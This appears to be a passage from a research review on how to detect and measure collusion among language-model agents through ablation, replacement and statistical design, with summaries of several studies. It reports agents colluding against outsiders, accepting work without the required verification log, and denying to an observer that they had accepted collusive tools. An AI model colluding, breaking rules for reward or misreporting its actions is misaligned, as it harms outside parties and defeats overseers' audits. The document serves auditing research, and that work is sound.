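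Erasing memory has a similar problem. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025) simulates groups of malicious agents that spread false claims on a social network. Removing the reflections that group members shared made the groups less harmful and less adaptable, but so did removing reflection altogether. The groups may have become less harmful because they could no longer learn from feedback, rather than because they could no longer coordinate. An experimenter could separate these explanations by erasing an equal amount of memory that concerns only the task in other populations.

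Random reassignment removes differences in ability but does not disable anything, so the experimenter has to combine it with another ablation. With six agents, the experimenter draws one of the 15 possible pairs for each population, then decides at random whether that pair gets a private channel. The result is the channel's average effect over all pairs, which may differ from its effect on the one pair that would have formed by itself.

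Deletion is the easiest ablation to misread. Suppose the six agents share work worth 60 in total, and four agents can still do all of it. If the experimenter deletes the two colluders, the other four earn 15 each:

| Population | Members | Outsiders | Apparent outsider loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition operating | 13 | 8 | |
| Members deleted | None | 60/4 = 15 | 7 |
| Members replaced with matched agents | 10 | 60/6 = 10 | 2 |

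Deleting the two coalition members makes it seem that each outsider had lost 7, but 5 of that comes from sharing with fewer agents. Deleting two agents from an honest population would also raise everyone else from 10 to 15. Matched replacement keeps the population at six, so it gives the true loss of 2. It also gives each member's gain of 3, which deletion can't measure because it leaves no agents in the members' places to compare them with.

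Deleting an agent can also stop the whole system from working. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents That Matter*, note that a team may be unable to run without the agent that assigns its tasks. Researchers sometimes score such a team as zero, which confuses the agent's contribution to the work with its role in keeping the system running. Language models can't reliably predict a team's results after a removal either. When Lu and colleagues tested one on a planning task, its predictions disagreed with real reruns in 30% to 52% of cases.

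### Finding a fair replacement

A replacement is useful only if it is as capable as the member it replaces. A weaker one can make the coalition look more profitable and more harmful than it is. Suppose the two replacements earn only 8 each, while the total stays at 60. The other four then earn (60 − 16)/4 = 11 each. The members' gain appears to be 13 − 8 = 5 instead of 3, and the outsiders' loss appears to be 11 − 8 = 3 instead of 2.

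The experimenter can check for this by running members and candidate replacements in honest populations and keeping the candidates whose average payoff matches the members'. Lu and colleagues replaced the model behind an agent while keeping its role, prompt, tools and communication links. The measured effect still depended on the replacement model, so it is worth using more than one. *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogame* (2026) shows how to hold everything else constant. Three simpler algorithms each took one seat in 60 board-game matches, and all three had the same rules, starting positions, opponents and seats.

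The experimenter can also swap partners between two colluding pairs that trained separately. If A trained with B, and C with D, one population gets A and D and another gets C and B. Every agent keeps its ability, but neither new pair has trained together. The swap doesn't remove the collusion if both pairs learned the same rule, such as charging a high price and punishing undercutting. Two copies of one language model may also coordinate the first time they interact.

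Agents can also earn less because they have not trained with their new partners, as happened to Q-learners in earlier experiments. The experimenter can measure this effect by putting the same replacements into honest populations. If payoffs fall there too, part of the apparent member gain comes from unfamiliarity rather than lost collusion.

### Extra communication and placebo splits

A private channel gives two agents secrecy, but also more opportunity to write and plan. Zheng and colleagues measured how much writing alone can matter by adding a condition in which each agent had no partner but generated as much text as the agents that talked.

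| Condition | Average shift, first budget task | Average shift, second budget task |
|---|---|---|
| Briefing only | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Briefing and writing alone | 1.45 | 1.43 |
| Briefing and conversation | 1.68 | 1.63 |

Writing alone reproduced about three quarters of the shift in personality scores that conversation seemed to cause. The remaining difference could be due to chance (p = 0.14 and 0.39). Although these results don't measure payoffs, researchers who run a coalition experiment without a writing-only control could easily mistake the effect of extra planning for collusion.

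The main control gives everyone the same extra communication. In the six-agent example, the experimenter splits the agents into three pairs and gives each pair a private channel with the same message limit. Suppose the extra planning helps and everyone earns 11. Against this control, the coalition's member gain is 13 − 11 = 2 and its outsider loss is 11 − 8 = 3. The outsiders are harmed because only two agents have a channel. A further arm isolates the effect of secrecy by letting everyone read the pair's channel.

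*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* also offered fair tools to all players, but only to compare how often agents accepted them. The tools' effect on payoffs would be worth testing.

A placebo split applies the analysis to populations in which nothing changed. For this, the researchers split their tool-free sequences at the game number where the other sequences gained a tool. The table shows average scores per game before and after two agents gained a private channel. Liar's Bar is a bluffing card game. In Cleanup, agents collect apples, keep a river clean so that more apples grow, and can freeze each other for a few steps.

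| Game and group | With the channel, before → after | Tool-free, before → after | Difference between the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Bar, members | 10.33 → 31.80 | 8.36 → 8.65 | +21.18 |
| Liar's Bar, outsiders | 2.99 → 3.06 | 3.90 → 3.89 | +0.08 |
| Cleanup, members | 6.79 → 5.87 | 6.33 → 5.96 | −0.55 |
| Cleanup, outsiders | 5.54 → 0.32 | 5.33 → 5.84 | −5.73 |

The Liar's Bar outsiders averaged 2.99 before the channel opened and 3.06 after. By these figures, they lost nothing measurable when it opened, while the members gained a great deal. The researchers count the outsiders as victims because they averaged 3.89 in the tool-free games, but the gap between the two sets of runs existed before the channel opened, so the channel did not cause it. In Cleanup, the outsiders lost nearly everything and the members gained nothing.

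Neither conclusion is secure, because each condition had only three runs. The researchers call their significance tests exploratory because the tests treat games as independent even when they belong to the same sequence.

An experimenter with many untreated populations can also repeatedly divide them at random into two imaginary arms. A sound test at the 5% level should find a significant difference in about 5% of the splits. If it finds one much more often, the analysis is probably treating related observations as independent.

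### How many populations to run

The number of populations depends on how much payoffs vary from one population to the next. For two arms of equal size,

populations per arm = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² ÷ δ²

where σ is the standard deviation between populations and δ is the effect to detect. The value 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84 to 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. Suppose the members' average payoff has a standard deviation of 4 between populations, and so does the outsiders'.

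| Effect | Size | Populations per arm |
|---|---|---|
| Member gain | 3 | 28 |
| Outsider loss | 2 | 63 |
| Fall in everyone's total payoff | 2 | About 1,260 |

It is better to plan the number of populations around the smaller effect, the outsider loss. An experimenter who planned only for the member gain would run 28 populations per arm and have a 46% chance of detecting the outsider loss. If the test missed that loss, collusion could look like benign cooperation.

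The last row assumes that the members' and outsiders' averages vary independently. The total then has a standard deviation of about 18, much larger than that of either average, because it adds up six agents' payoffs. Experimenters will often be able to establish who gained and who lost, but not whether the total fell.

Collusion requires that members gain and outsiders lose, so both tests must be positive. The experimenter can run each at the 5% level without correcting for multiple testing, because requiring two positive results makes a false finding of collusion less likely.

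Matched pairs can reduce the number of populations needed. The experimenter starts two populations with the same random seed, and so the same tasks and conditions, then disables the coalition in one of them, chosen at random. If payoffs in the paired populations have a correlation of 0.6, detecting the member gain takes about 12 pairs instead of 28 populations per arm, and detecting the outsider loss takes about 26 pairs instead of 63 populations per arm. In the *Colosseum* experiments, Nakamura and colleagues used seeds to set the agents' order, the random communication networks and the task itself. But a seed may not fix what a language model writes, so the experimenter needs to check the correlation in a pilot.

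The standard deviation also has to be estimated from a pilot, and the estimate from a small pilot can be far off. If ten populations give a standard deviation of 4, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 2.8 to 7.3. Detecting the member gain would then take between 14 and 93 populations per arm.

With very few populations, no result can be statistically significant. An exact permutation test compares the observed difference with the difference under every other way of assigning the same populations to the two arms. Three populations per arm allow 20 assignments, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/20 = 0.10. Four per arm allow 70, which lowers the minimum to about 0.03. Zheng and colleagues met this limit in several comparisons and therefore presented one of them as exploratory.

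The formula covers experiments that randomise only populations. *Statistical Inference and Power Analysis for Direct and Spillover Effects* (2020) addresses experiments that also randomise individuals within each group.

### When agents adapt to the ablation

Agents may change their behavior after an ablation. Members that lose their channel can learn to coordinate by watching each other, and outsiders can stop guarding against a coalition that no longer operates. The experimenter should therefore measure payoffs before and after agents adapt.

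In a frozen comparison, all learning stops when the ablation takes effect. Reinforcement learners keep their current policies. Language-model agents start each episode from a saved copy of their memory, and the experimenter discards anything they add. Zheng and colleagues used saved states this way to repeat their personality test without running new conversations. An experimenter can also continue one population twice from the same saved state, once with the channel open and once with it closed, to produce a closely matched pair.

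In a re-adapted comparison, every agent keeps learning until payoffs settle. Populations with the coalition intact must run for just as long, because their agents are still learning too. The invented figures below show how the results can differ.

| Population | Members | Outsiders | Member gain | Outsider loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition operating | 13 | 8 | | |
| Channel closed, agents frozen | 9 | 9 | 4 | 1 |
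| Channel closed, agents re-adapted | 10 | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Channel closed, members found another way to coordinate | 12 | 8.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Frozen members still act as though messages will arrive, so they do badly, and this exaggerates the member gain. Frozen outsiders still defend themselves, which hides part of their loss. The re-adapted figures are usually more useful to a regulator, who wants to know what people would earn if the coalition stayed disabled. The frozen figures show how much current payoffs depend on the coordination.

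In the last row, most of the coalition survives the ablation. An auditor who looked only at payoffs would conclude that the coalition mattered little. Before relying on a small effect, the experimenter should check that the members have stopped reacting to each other, for example by forcing one of them to deviate.

*Colosseum* lets us recalculate the joint reward for different coalition decisions, which is an even stricter kind of freezing. This takes little compute, but it holds the outsiders' actions fixed, so it leaves out any change in how they respond.

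Outsiders may also leave. In Kim and colleagues' model, a coalition can create new tipping points in how many participants stay. If the worst-affected outsiders drop out and the experimenter averages only over those who remain, the outsiders' loss will look too small. The experimenter should count everyone who was there at the start and decide in advance what payoff to assign to those who leave.

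### When coalitions form by choice

Some coalitions exist only because agents choose to form them. An experimenter can't randomise that choice, but can randomise the opportunity by offering a private channel to the populations in one arm and not to those in the other. The difference between the arms is the effect of the opportunity, provided the experimenter counts every population that received the offer, including those in which no coalition formed.

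In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of a private channel, but only 30% of its own offers led to a working coalition, largely because it often invited Claude Sonnet 4.5, which refused every invitation. Any difference between games where a coalition formed and games where none did would therefore partly reflect GPT-4.1's choice of partner.

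Suppose that 30% of offers produce a coalition, and that a coalition has a member gain of 3 and an outsider loss of 2. The opportunity then raises the designated members' average payoff by only 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 and lowers the outsiders' by 0.6. Dividing by 0.3 recovers 3 and 2, the effects in populations where the offer led to a coalition. This works only if the following conditions hold:

- No coalition forms without an offer.
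- The offer affects payoffs only by enabling a coalition.

With language models, the offer may well violate the second condition, because reading about a secret channel could make an agent suspicious or give it the idea of colluding by other means. Offering agents in the other arm a harmless tool would remove part of this difference, but not the part caused by the suggestion of secrecy.

The smaller effects also need much larger samples. Detecting an effect of 0.9 instead of 3 takes about 310 populations per arm, and detecting 0.6 takes about 700.

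The division is also unsafe if agents in the same population receive separate offers. *Causal Spillover Effects Using Instrumental Variables* (2020) shows that the result generally mixes the effect on an agent with effects from its peers, using weights that add up to more than one. If nobody can take the treatment without an offer, the paper's method can still recover the average effect on agents that accept and the spillover onto agents whose peers accept. *Spillover Effects in Cluster Randomized Trials with Noncompliance* (2018) defines similar effects for trials that randomise whole groups. An agent's willingness to accept may depend on how many others have an offer. *A Bayesian Analysis of Two-Stage Randomized Experiments in the Presence of Interference* (2021) allows for this by identifying the agents willing to accept at one offer rate and measuring effects on them at another.

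A simpler design is to obtain consent before randomising. Agents in every population choose partners and accept or refuse, and the experimenter then opens the channel for a random half of the willing pairs. Both arms contain the same kind of pair, so comparing them measures the effect of the channel directly and needs no division. The drawback is that two agents without a channel now know that the other is willing, and may coordinate in public.

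### The procedure

1. Name the suspected members, the outsiders and the payoffs to count, using data that the experiment will not reuse. State the baseline and the length of the runs.
2. Choose an ablation that removes the suspected means of coordination. Add an arm that gives everyone the same extra communication, or one that tests the replacements in honest populations, depending on the ablation.
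3. Run a pilot to estimate the standard deviation between populations, then calculate the sample size for the smallest effect that matters.
4. Set up matched pairs of populations and decide at random which one in each pair keeps its coalition. If coalitions form by choice, randomise the opportunity instead.
5. Check that the coalition operates in one arm and has stopped in the other, before looking at payoffs.
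6. Measure payoffs with the agents frozen and again after they have adapted.
7. Calculate one average for members and one for outsiders in each population. Compare the arms, and report member gain and outsider loss with confidence intervals.
8. Run the same analysis on a placebo split.
9. Repeat the experiment with a second ablation that has different side effects.

| Member gain | Outsider loss | What else should hold | Conclusion |
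|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | Both remain after adaptation, and neither appears in the placebo split | Collusion |
| Positive | Zero or negative | The interval for outsider loss excludes any loss large enough to matter | Benign cooperation |
| Zero or negative | Positive | The loss does not come from a change in the number or ability of agents | Harm without gain |
| Near zero | Near zero | Both intervals are narrow, and the ablation did stop the coordination | No effect |

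If closing the channel changes nothing but matched replacement lowers the members' payoffs and raises the outsiders', the members may be coordinating without messages. The replacements may also be weaker agents, so the experimenter should check their ability again before concluding that the members are colluding.

A result near zero is evidence of no effect only when the confidence interval is narrow. With 63 populations per arm and a standard deviation of 4, the 95% interval extends about 1.4 on either side of the estimate. An estimated outsider loss of zero would then rule out a loss of 2 but not a loss of 1.

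## What removal and replacement experiments have found

Several recent experiments on language-model agents have used parts of this procedure. In some, the members of a coalition kept their habits after it was broken up.

### A secret tool for two agents

*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* separates an agent's decision to accept a collusive tool from the effects of using it. Zeng and Rudzicz offered one of four players a private channel or a strategic hint. Their standard offer described the tool as secret and unfair to the others. The tool worked only if the player's chosen partner also agreed, and the other two players learned nothing about it.

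The private channel tests what agents do with an opportunity to collude, because partners write their own messages on it. The hint gives the pair ready-made advice, so it tests what happens when they follow someone else's plan. In Liar's Bar, the advice is not to challenge each other even when they suspect a bluff.

Ten of 12 models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B refused every standard offer, but when a neutral description left out the unfairness, Claude accepted the channel every time and Qwen 58% of the time. An experimenter who randomises the opportunity to collude should keep the wording constant, because it affects how many coalitions form.

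Asking agents whether they have joined a coalition is not a reliable check. Zeng and Rudzicz asked four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to state publicly whether they had accepted a tool. Agents that had accepted a collusive tool denied it in 72 of 456 reports. Nearly all the denials came when the prompt said that the observer would see only the public report.

The experiments on payoffs used much smaller models (Mistral-7B, LLaMA-3-8B, LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B) and only three random seeds per condition. The table below adds results for the hint to the earlier results for the channel. All figures are changes in average score per game, minus the change in the tool-free runs.

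| Game and tool | Member gain | Outsider loss |
|---|---|---|
| Liar's Bar, private channel | 21.18 | −0.08 |
| Liar's Bar, hint | 9.72 | −0.73 |
| Cleanup, private channel | −0.55 | 5.73 |
| Cleanup, hint | 0.47 | 6.67 |

No row shows a clear gain for members together with a clear loss for outsiders.

In Liar's Bar, members gained by not challenging each other's bluffs. With the channel, the share of plays they challenged fell from 97.6% to 30.7%. Only the next player may challenge a play, so the other two players lose nothing directly when a partner doesn't challenge. A player also earns two points for emptying its hand unchallenged, and no opponent loses points as a result. The scoring therefore lets one pair gain without the other pair losing, although Zeng and Rudzicz call the game purely competitive.

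### Harm without a demonstrated gain

Cleanup had the opposite result. After the hint, members' average score rose only from 6.35 to 6.61 apples per game (p = 0.567), and a change that small would be common even if the hint had no effect. The outsiders' average fell from 6.19 to 0.06. In the tool-free runs, the same two outsiders' average rose slightly, from 5.76 to 6.30, so time doesn't explain the drop.

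This result shows harm but does not establish whether the members gained. The reported effect size implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.8 to +1.3 apples per game for the members' before-and-after change. That interval is too narrow because it treats games in the same run as independent. A modest gain is still possible and would make this collusion by the working definition.

The averages give little support to Zeng and Rudzicz's argument that the members did gain, which they base on the members' cumulative scores ending above those of the same players without tools. With the channel, each member collected about 121 apples over 20 games, practically the same as without it. With the hint, each collected about 130, compared with about 114 without it, but those members were already ahead before the hint arrived. If that lead had continued, it would account for about two thirds of the difference.

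The players' actions suggest why the members didn't gain what the outsiders lost. Members spent about two thirds of their actions, or about 20 each in a 30-step game, trying to freeze a neighbour, both before and after they got a tool. Each hit freezes a player for five steps, so six well-timed hits can keep one outsider frozen for the whole game. Since the number of attempts barely changed, the members had probably switched from freezing each other to targeting the outsiders.

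But the outsiders had also done most of the cleaning, which makes apples grow. In the channel runs, they spent 31% of their actions cleaning before the tool arrived and less than 1% afterwards, while the members never spent more than 4%. The members then had fewer rivals for the apples, but probably fewer apples to collect. With the hint, the four players' combined score fell from about 25 apples per game to 13.

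### Collusion that feedback teaches

The agents in these games received an offer to collude. *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (Shi, Zhang and Yang, 2026) studies agents that began to break a rule together without any offer or instruction. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that this happened in 93.6% of the original study's runs across ten models, and explains why.

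The test is the one Rose and colleagues adapted for their probes. In each of ten episodes, two agents complete separate tasks, and each may accept the other's work only after receiving the complete log of tool calls. The log is too long to send, so an agent can follow the rule only by rejecting the work. An episode counts as collusive if both agents accept anyway.

The feedback rewards something different from following the rule. An agent earns 10 points if its verdict matches whether the other's work was actually correct. If the work is correct with probability p, then

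expected reward for accepting = 10p, and expected reward for rejecting = 10(1 − p).

Luo and colleagues' agents completed about 87% of their tasks correctly. Accepting without the log therefore earned 8.7 points on average, and following the rule earned 1.3.

An operator might respond by penalising agents that accept faulty work. Suppose a right verdict scores 1, a wrong one scores −1, and accepting faulty work loses a further λ. If p is the probability that the work is sound, rejecting without the log scores higher on average only if λ exceeds (4p − 2)/(1 − p). That threshold is about 11 at p = 87% and 36 at p = 95%. More capable agents are therefore harder to deter this way.

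Agents also write private notes after each episode. In public records from the original experiment, 98 of 100 Qwen3.6 agents wrote a note relaxing the rule before they first accepted without a log. Agents that were still rejecting switched to accepting in the next episode 63.8% of the time after such a note and 11.4% of the time after other notes. The notes may have caused the change, or they may have only recorded a change already happening.

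An agent is rewarded for accepting regardless of the other agent's verdict. Mutual acceptance could therefore be two habits learned separately from feedback rather than a coalition in which each member's behavior depends on the other's.

It also isn't clear that outsiders lose. In every 100 pieces of work, accepting everything would let 13 faulty ones through, while following the rule would reject 87 good ones. Accepting everything is worse for the operator only if letting a faulty piece through does more than about 6.7 times as much harm as rejecting a good one. The experiments measure the agents' verdicts but not the harm that results from them.

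### Changing one thing after collusion has formed

*Sticky Collusion* uses this game with code-checking tasks and two rounds of messages per episode. Joshua Adrian Cahyono let pairs play for rewards until both agents had accepted without a log in two episodes, then saved their complete history. He collected 15 histories for each of three models. He resumed each history under different conditions, so differences between the results cannot be due to how the collusion had formed.

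| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reward continues) | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents not told | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Penalty of 10 points, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops, one agent replaced | 0% | 0% | 0% |
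| Reward continues, one agent replaced | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| Reward continues, both agents replaced | 12% | 79% | 16% |
| Reward stops, both memories wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The percentages are the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted, usually over four or five episodes.

Pairs that never received a reward never colluded, so the reward was necessary to start collusion. Whether collusion continues after the reward is removed may depend on the task. In a small pilot that used five GPT-6-Luna histories and replaced code checks with database searches, collusion continued in only 1 of 25 episodes after the agents were told that the reward had been removed.

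The unexplained penalty is a weaker test than it appears, because rejecting may have earned only slightly more than accepting. An agent lost 10 points each time it accepted without the log. If p is the probability that the other agent is right, accepting earned an average of 10p − 10 points and rejecting earned 10(1 − p). Rejecting was better by 20(1 − p), which is only 2 points if the other agent is right 90% of the time. A penalty of 30 points would show more clearly whether agents respond to penalties. The audit message, which named the violation, had a much larger effect on GPT-6-Luna than the same penalty without an explanation.

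The effect of wiping part of the agents' memories depended on the model and on what was removed. In each row below, the reward ended without announcement and one part of both agents' memories was removed.

| Part removed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past messages | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| Private notes | 66% | 100% | 90% |
| Reasons given for verdicts | 26% | 99% | 100% |

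Private notes seem to matter more at the start of collusion than later. Once agents had begun to accept summaries, they could see from their old messages and verdicts that a summary had been good enough before.

A pilot with five GPT-6-Luna histories tested whether collusion could sustain itself after the reward stopped. Agents that remembered only the last five episodes colluded in 24% of the first five unrewarded episodes and in none of the next five. Agents with their full history colluded in 72% of episodes throughout. Memories of the rewarded period appear to have sustained collusion, since memories of later, unrewarded collusion were not enough.

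Cahyono then removed the cause of the collusion by telling the pairs that complete logs could now be sent, and planted faults in one agent's work for three episodes. Former colluders accepted the faulty work in 0 of 45, 0 of 45 and 2 of 45 cases, about the same as agents with wiped memories. This worked without the operator having to catch anyone. However, the test shows only that agents use a log when they receive one, not that they would refuse to accept work if the other agent failed to send a log.

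### Replacing a partner

With one colluder replaced and the reward stopped, the remaining colluder still accepted unverified work in 73% of its verdicts with GPT-6-Luna, 99% with DeepSeek and 56% with Gemini. The first table shows zeros for replacement because the new agent always rejected, so the two agents never both accepted. An auditor who counted only mutual acceptance would therefore miss the remaining colluder's behavior.

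When the reward continued, the newcomer learned to accept too. Collusion formed again within five episodes in half of the GPT-6-Luna runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. For Gemini, it returned in 13 of 15 runs, compared with 4 of 15. DeepSeek pairs colluded every time in both conditions. Collusion also formed again in 69 of 90 runs in which the newcomer was a different model.

*Sticky Collusion* cites Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) as evidence that collusion between Q-learning sellers, by contrast, breaks down when they meet a new rival, because each seller's policy fits the rival it trained with. Suppose A and B have settled on a price of 1.80, while C and D have settled on 1.90. If A now meets D, the last prices are 1.80 and 1.90. A may rarely have seen that combination in training, or it may treat D's price as a departure that calls for punishment. A's table has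 no general rule for keeping prices high with any rival that does the same.

In the checking game, a language-model agent can learn a more general lesson, that a summary is sufficient evidence from any partner. Cahyono draws the contrast this way, but the two games also differ in their payoffs. In the pricing game, a high price is profitable only if the rival keeps its price high too, whereas in the checking game, accepting unverified work benefits the agent whatever the partner does. Replacing the partner therefore removes the benefit of collusion in the pricing game but not in the checking game.

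His own market pilot suggests that this difference matters. In three markets, pairs of GPT-6-Luna sellers had settled on collusive prices. Each market then ran for ten more periods, 30 in total. Both sellers stayed in the collusive range in all 30 periods when neither was replaced, but in only 9 of 30 when one was replaced. The replacements opened above the monopoly price, so the collusion ended without restoring competition. Three markets is a small sample, but the results show that language-model collusion can also break down with a new partner. A fair comparison would replace partners among both kinds of agent in the same game.

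Another pilot raises doubts about whether the agents in the checking game were loyal to each other. An auditor asked GPT-6-Luna agents whether their partner had sent the complete log. The colluding agents broke one rule in the same way, but none of their 60 answers was a lie, even though an honest "no" took 10 points from the partner.

### Retraining the agents

Replacing a colluder with an ordinary newcomer fails if the newcomer learns the same lesson. Luo and colleagues tried to train agents that wouldn't learn it. The agents still saw the misleading feedback during each run, but their training used a separate reward:

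| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Complete log received, verdict correct | +1 | +1 |
| Complete log received, verdict wrong | −1 | −1 |
| No complete log | −1 | 0 |

Without the log, an agent always does better by rejecting, however often the other agent is right. Adding the log makes a correct verdict better still, so rejecting everything is no longer the best strategy. The training also rewarded agents separately for solving their own tasks, because task success fell without that reward.

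The researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B on fewer than 200 interactions of six episodes each. On new ten-episode task sequences, the share of collusive episodes fell from 65.0% to 1.0%, with no detectable change in task success. Collusion also stayed at or near zero when the researchers reworded the rule or when they halved or doubled the message limit. Where the agents could send complete logs, acceptances backed by a log rose from 40.5% to 50.5% of verdicts, so the agents had not simply learned to reject.

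Trained agents still sometimes wrote notes that relaxed the rule, though less than half as often as before, and they followed such notes in the next verdict only 9% of the time, down from 72%. When the researchers paired a trained agent with an untrained one, the trained agent kept refusing to accept without the log. As in Cahyono's replacements, changing only one agent was enough to end mutual acceptance, but it did not change the other agent's behavior.

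This remedy depends on a rule that a program can check. Here the program checked that at least 99% of the original log appeared in the messages. Text matching cannot establish whether two sellers chose a high price independently, so a similar training reward for market agents would need one of the less certain tests for collusion.

### Asking a model to imagine the removal

Rerunning a population takes a lot of compute, so an auditor might instead ask a language model to read the log and predict what would have happened without certain agents. Lu and colleagues compared such predictions with real removals in cooperative teams of five agents on PlanCraft, a planning task set in Minecraft. Some teams also had an orchestrator that assigned the work.

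For each combination of agents, the researchers compared the success rate a judge model predicted with the rate in real runs. The table reports R² and rank correlation for two of the four judge models. R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones. Rank correlation measures how closely the judge's ordering of the combinations matched their actual order.

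| Team structure | GPT-5-mini: R² | GPT-5-mini: rank correlation | GPT-5.4: R² | GPT-5.4: rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No communication | 0.38 | 0.47 | −17.90 | 0.18 |
| Everyone shares findings | 0.78 | 0.72 | −10.21 | 0.56 |
| Orchestrator directs workers | −15.61 | 0.74 | −39.48 | 0.67 |
| Orchestrator, and workers share findings | −2.16 | −0.08 | −7.79 | −0.06 |

GPT-5-mini did reasonably well as a judge when everyone shared findings, but both it and the more capable GPT-5.4 failed badly on teams with an orchestrator. When workers communicated only through the orchestrator, the judges still ranked combinations fairly well, so their predictions might help an auditor choose which removals to actually run. When workers could also talk to each other, the judges' rankings were no better than chance. GPT-5.4 had a lower R² than GPT-5-mini in every structure, and common techniques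 for improving a judge didn't consistently help.

Most of the judges' errors were predictions that the remaining agents would succeed when they actually failed. An auditor who used such a judge to estimate what outsiders would earn without the coalition might set the baseline too high and overstate the outsiders' loss. The imagined removals used about 410,000 tokens, compared with 2.17 million for the real ones, but this saving is of little use if the baseline is wrong.

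Real removal and real replacement also led to different conclusions about which agents mattered. Lu and colleagues measured how evenly importance was spread across a team, on a scale where 1 means that all agents matter equally. In teams whose orchestrator directed all the workers, the score was 0.58 when they removed agents and 0.93 when they replaced an agent's underlying model. Removing the orchestrator left its role empty, which made that agent look crucial.

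They also found that removing one agent at a time identified the most important agents about as well as testing many combinations, while using between a half and a twelfth of the resources. This shortcut is more likely to miss a coalition. If three agents share a plan that any two can carry out, removing any one of them may change very little, although removing all three would end the plan.

### What the designs establish

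| Study | Populations compared | Payoffs measured | Time to adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and Rudzicz | Three runs per condition | Members and outsiders | 11 to 31 games after the tool arrived |
| *Sticky Collusion* | 15 saved histories per model, each resumed under the main conditions | None; the main measure is acceptance without the log | Usually three to five episodes |
| Luo and colleagues | The same task sequences before and after training | Task success, but no outsiders' payoffs | Ten episodes |
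| Lu and colleagues | The same tasks with different combinations of agents | One score for the whole team | Up to five rounds of communication within a task |

None of these studies randomised whole populations. This matters least in *Sticky Collusion*, which resumed the same history under several conditions and so matched its populations more closely than random assignment could. The study gives good evidence that wiping memory ends mutual acceptance in this game. But it used only pairs that had colluded within ten episodes, so it may overstate how persistent collusion is in general, and it can't show whether anyone outside the pair gained or lost.

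The secret-tools study measured both sides but had too few runs to average out chance differences. Before any tool was available, outsiders in Liar's Bar averaged 2.36 in the hint runs and 3.90 in the tool-free runs. The collapse in Cleanup is much larger than such differences and occurred with both tools, so the tools very probably caused it. It is less certain that private coordination caused the collapse in the hint runs, because the hint also gave members advice that nobody else had.

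Nakamura and colleagues' private-channel probe matched seeds across conditions, but it mainly measured regret, which can't replace the missing payoffs. Combining two of the designs would help more. An experimenter could save a Cleanup population just before introducing the tool, resume it many times with and without the tool, and record what all four players collect. Giving everyone a private partner in some runs would show how much of the harm comes from only one pair having the advantage.
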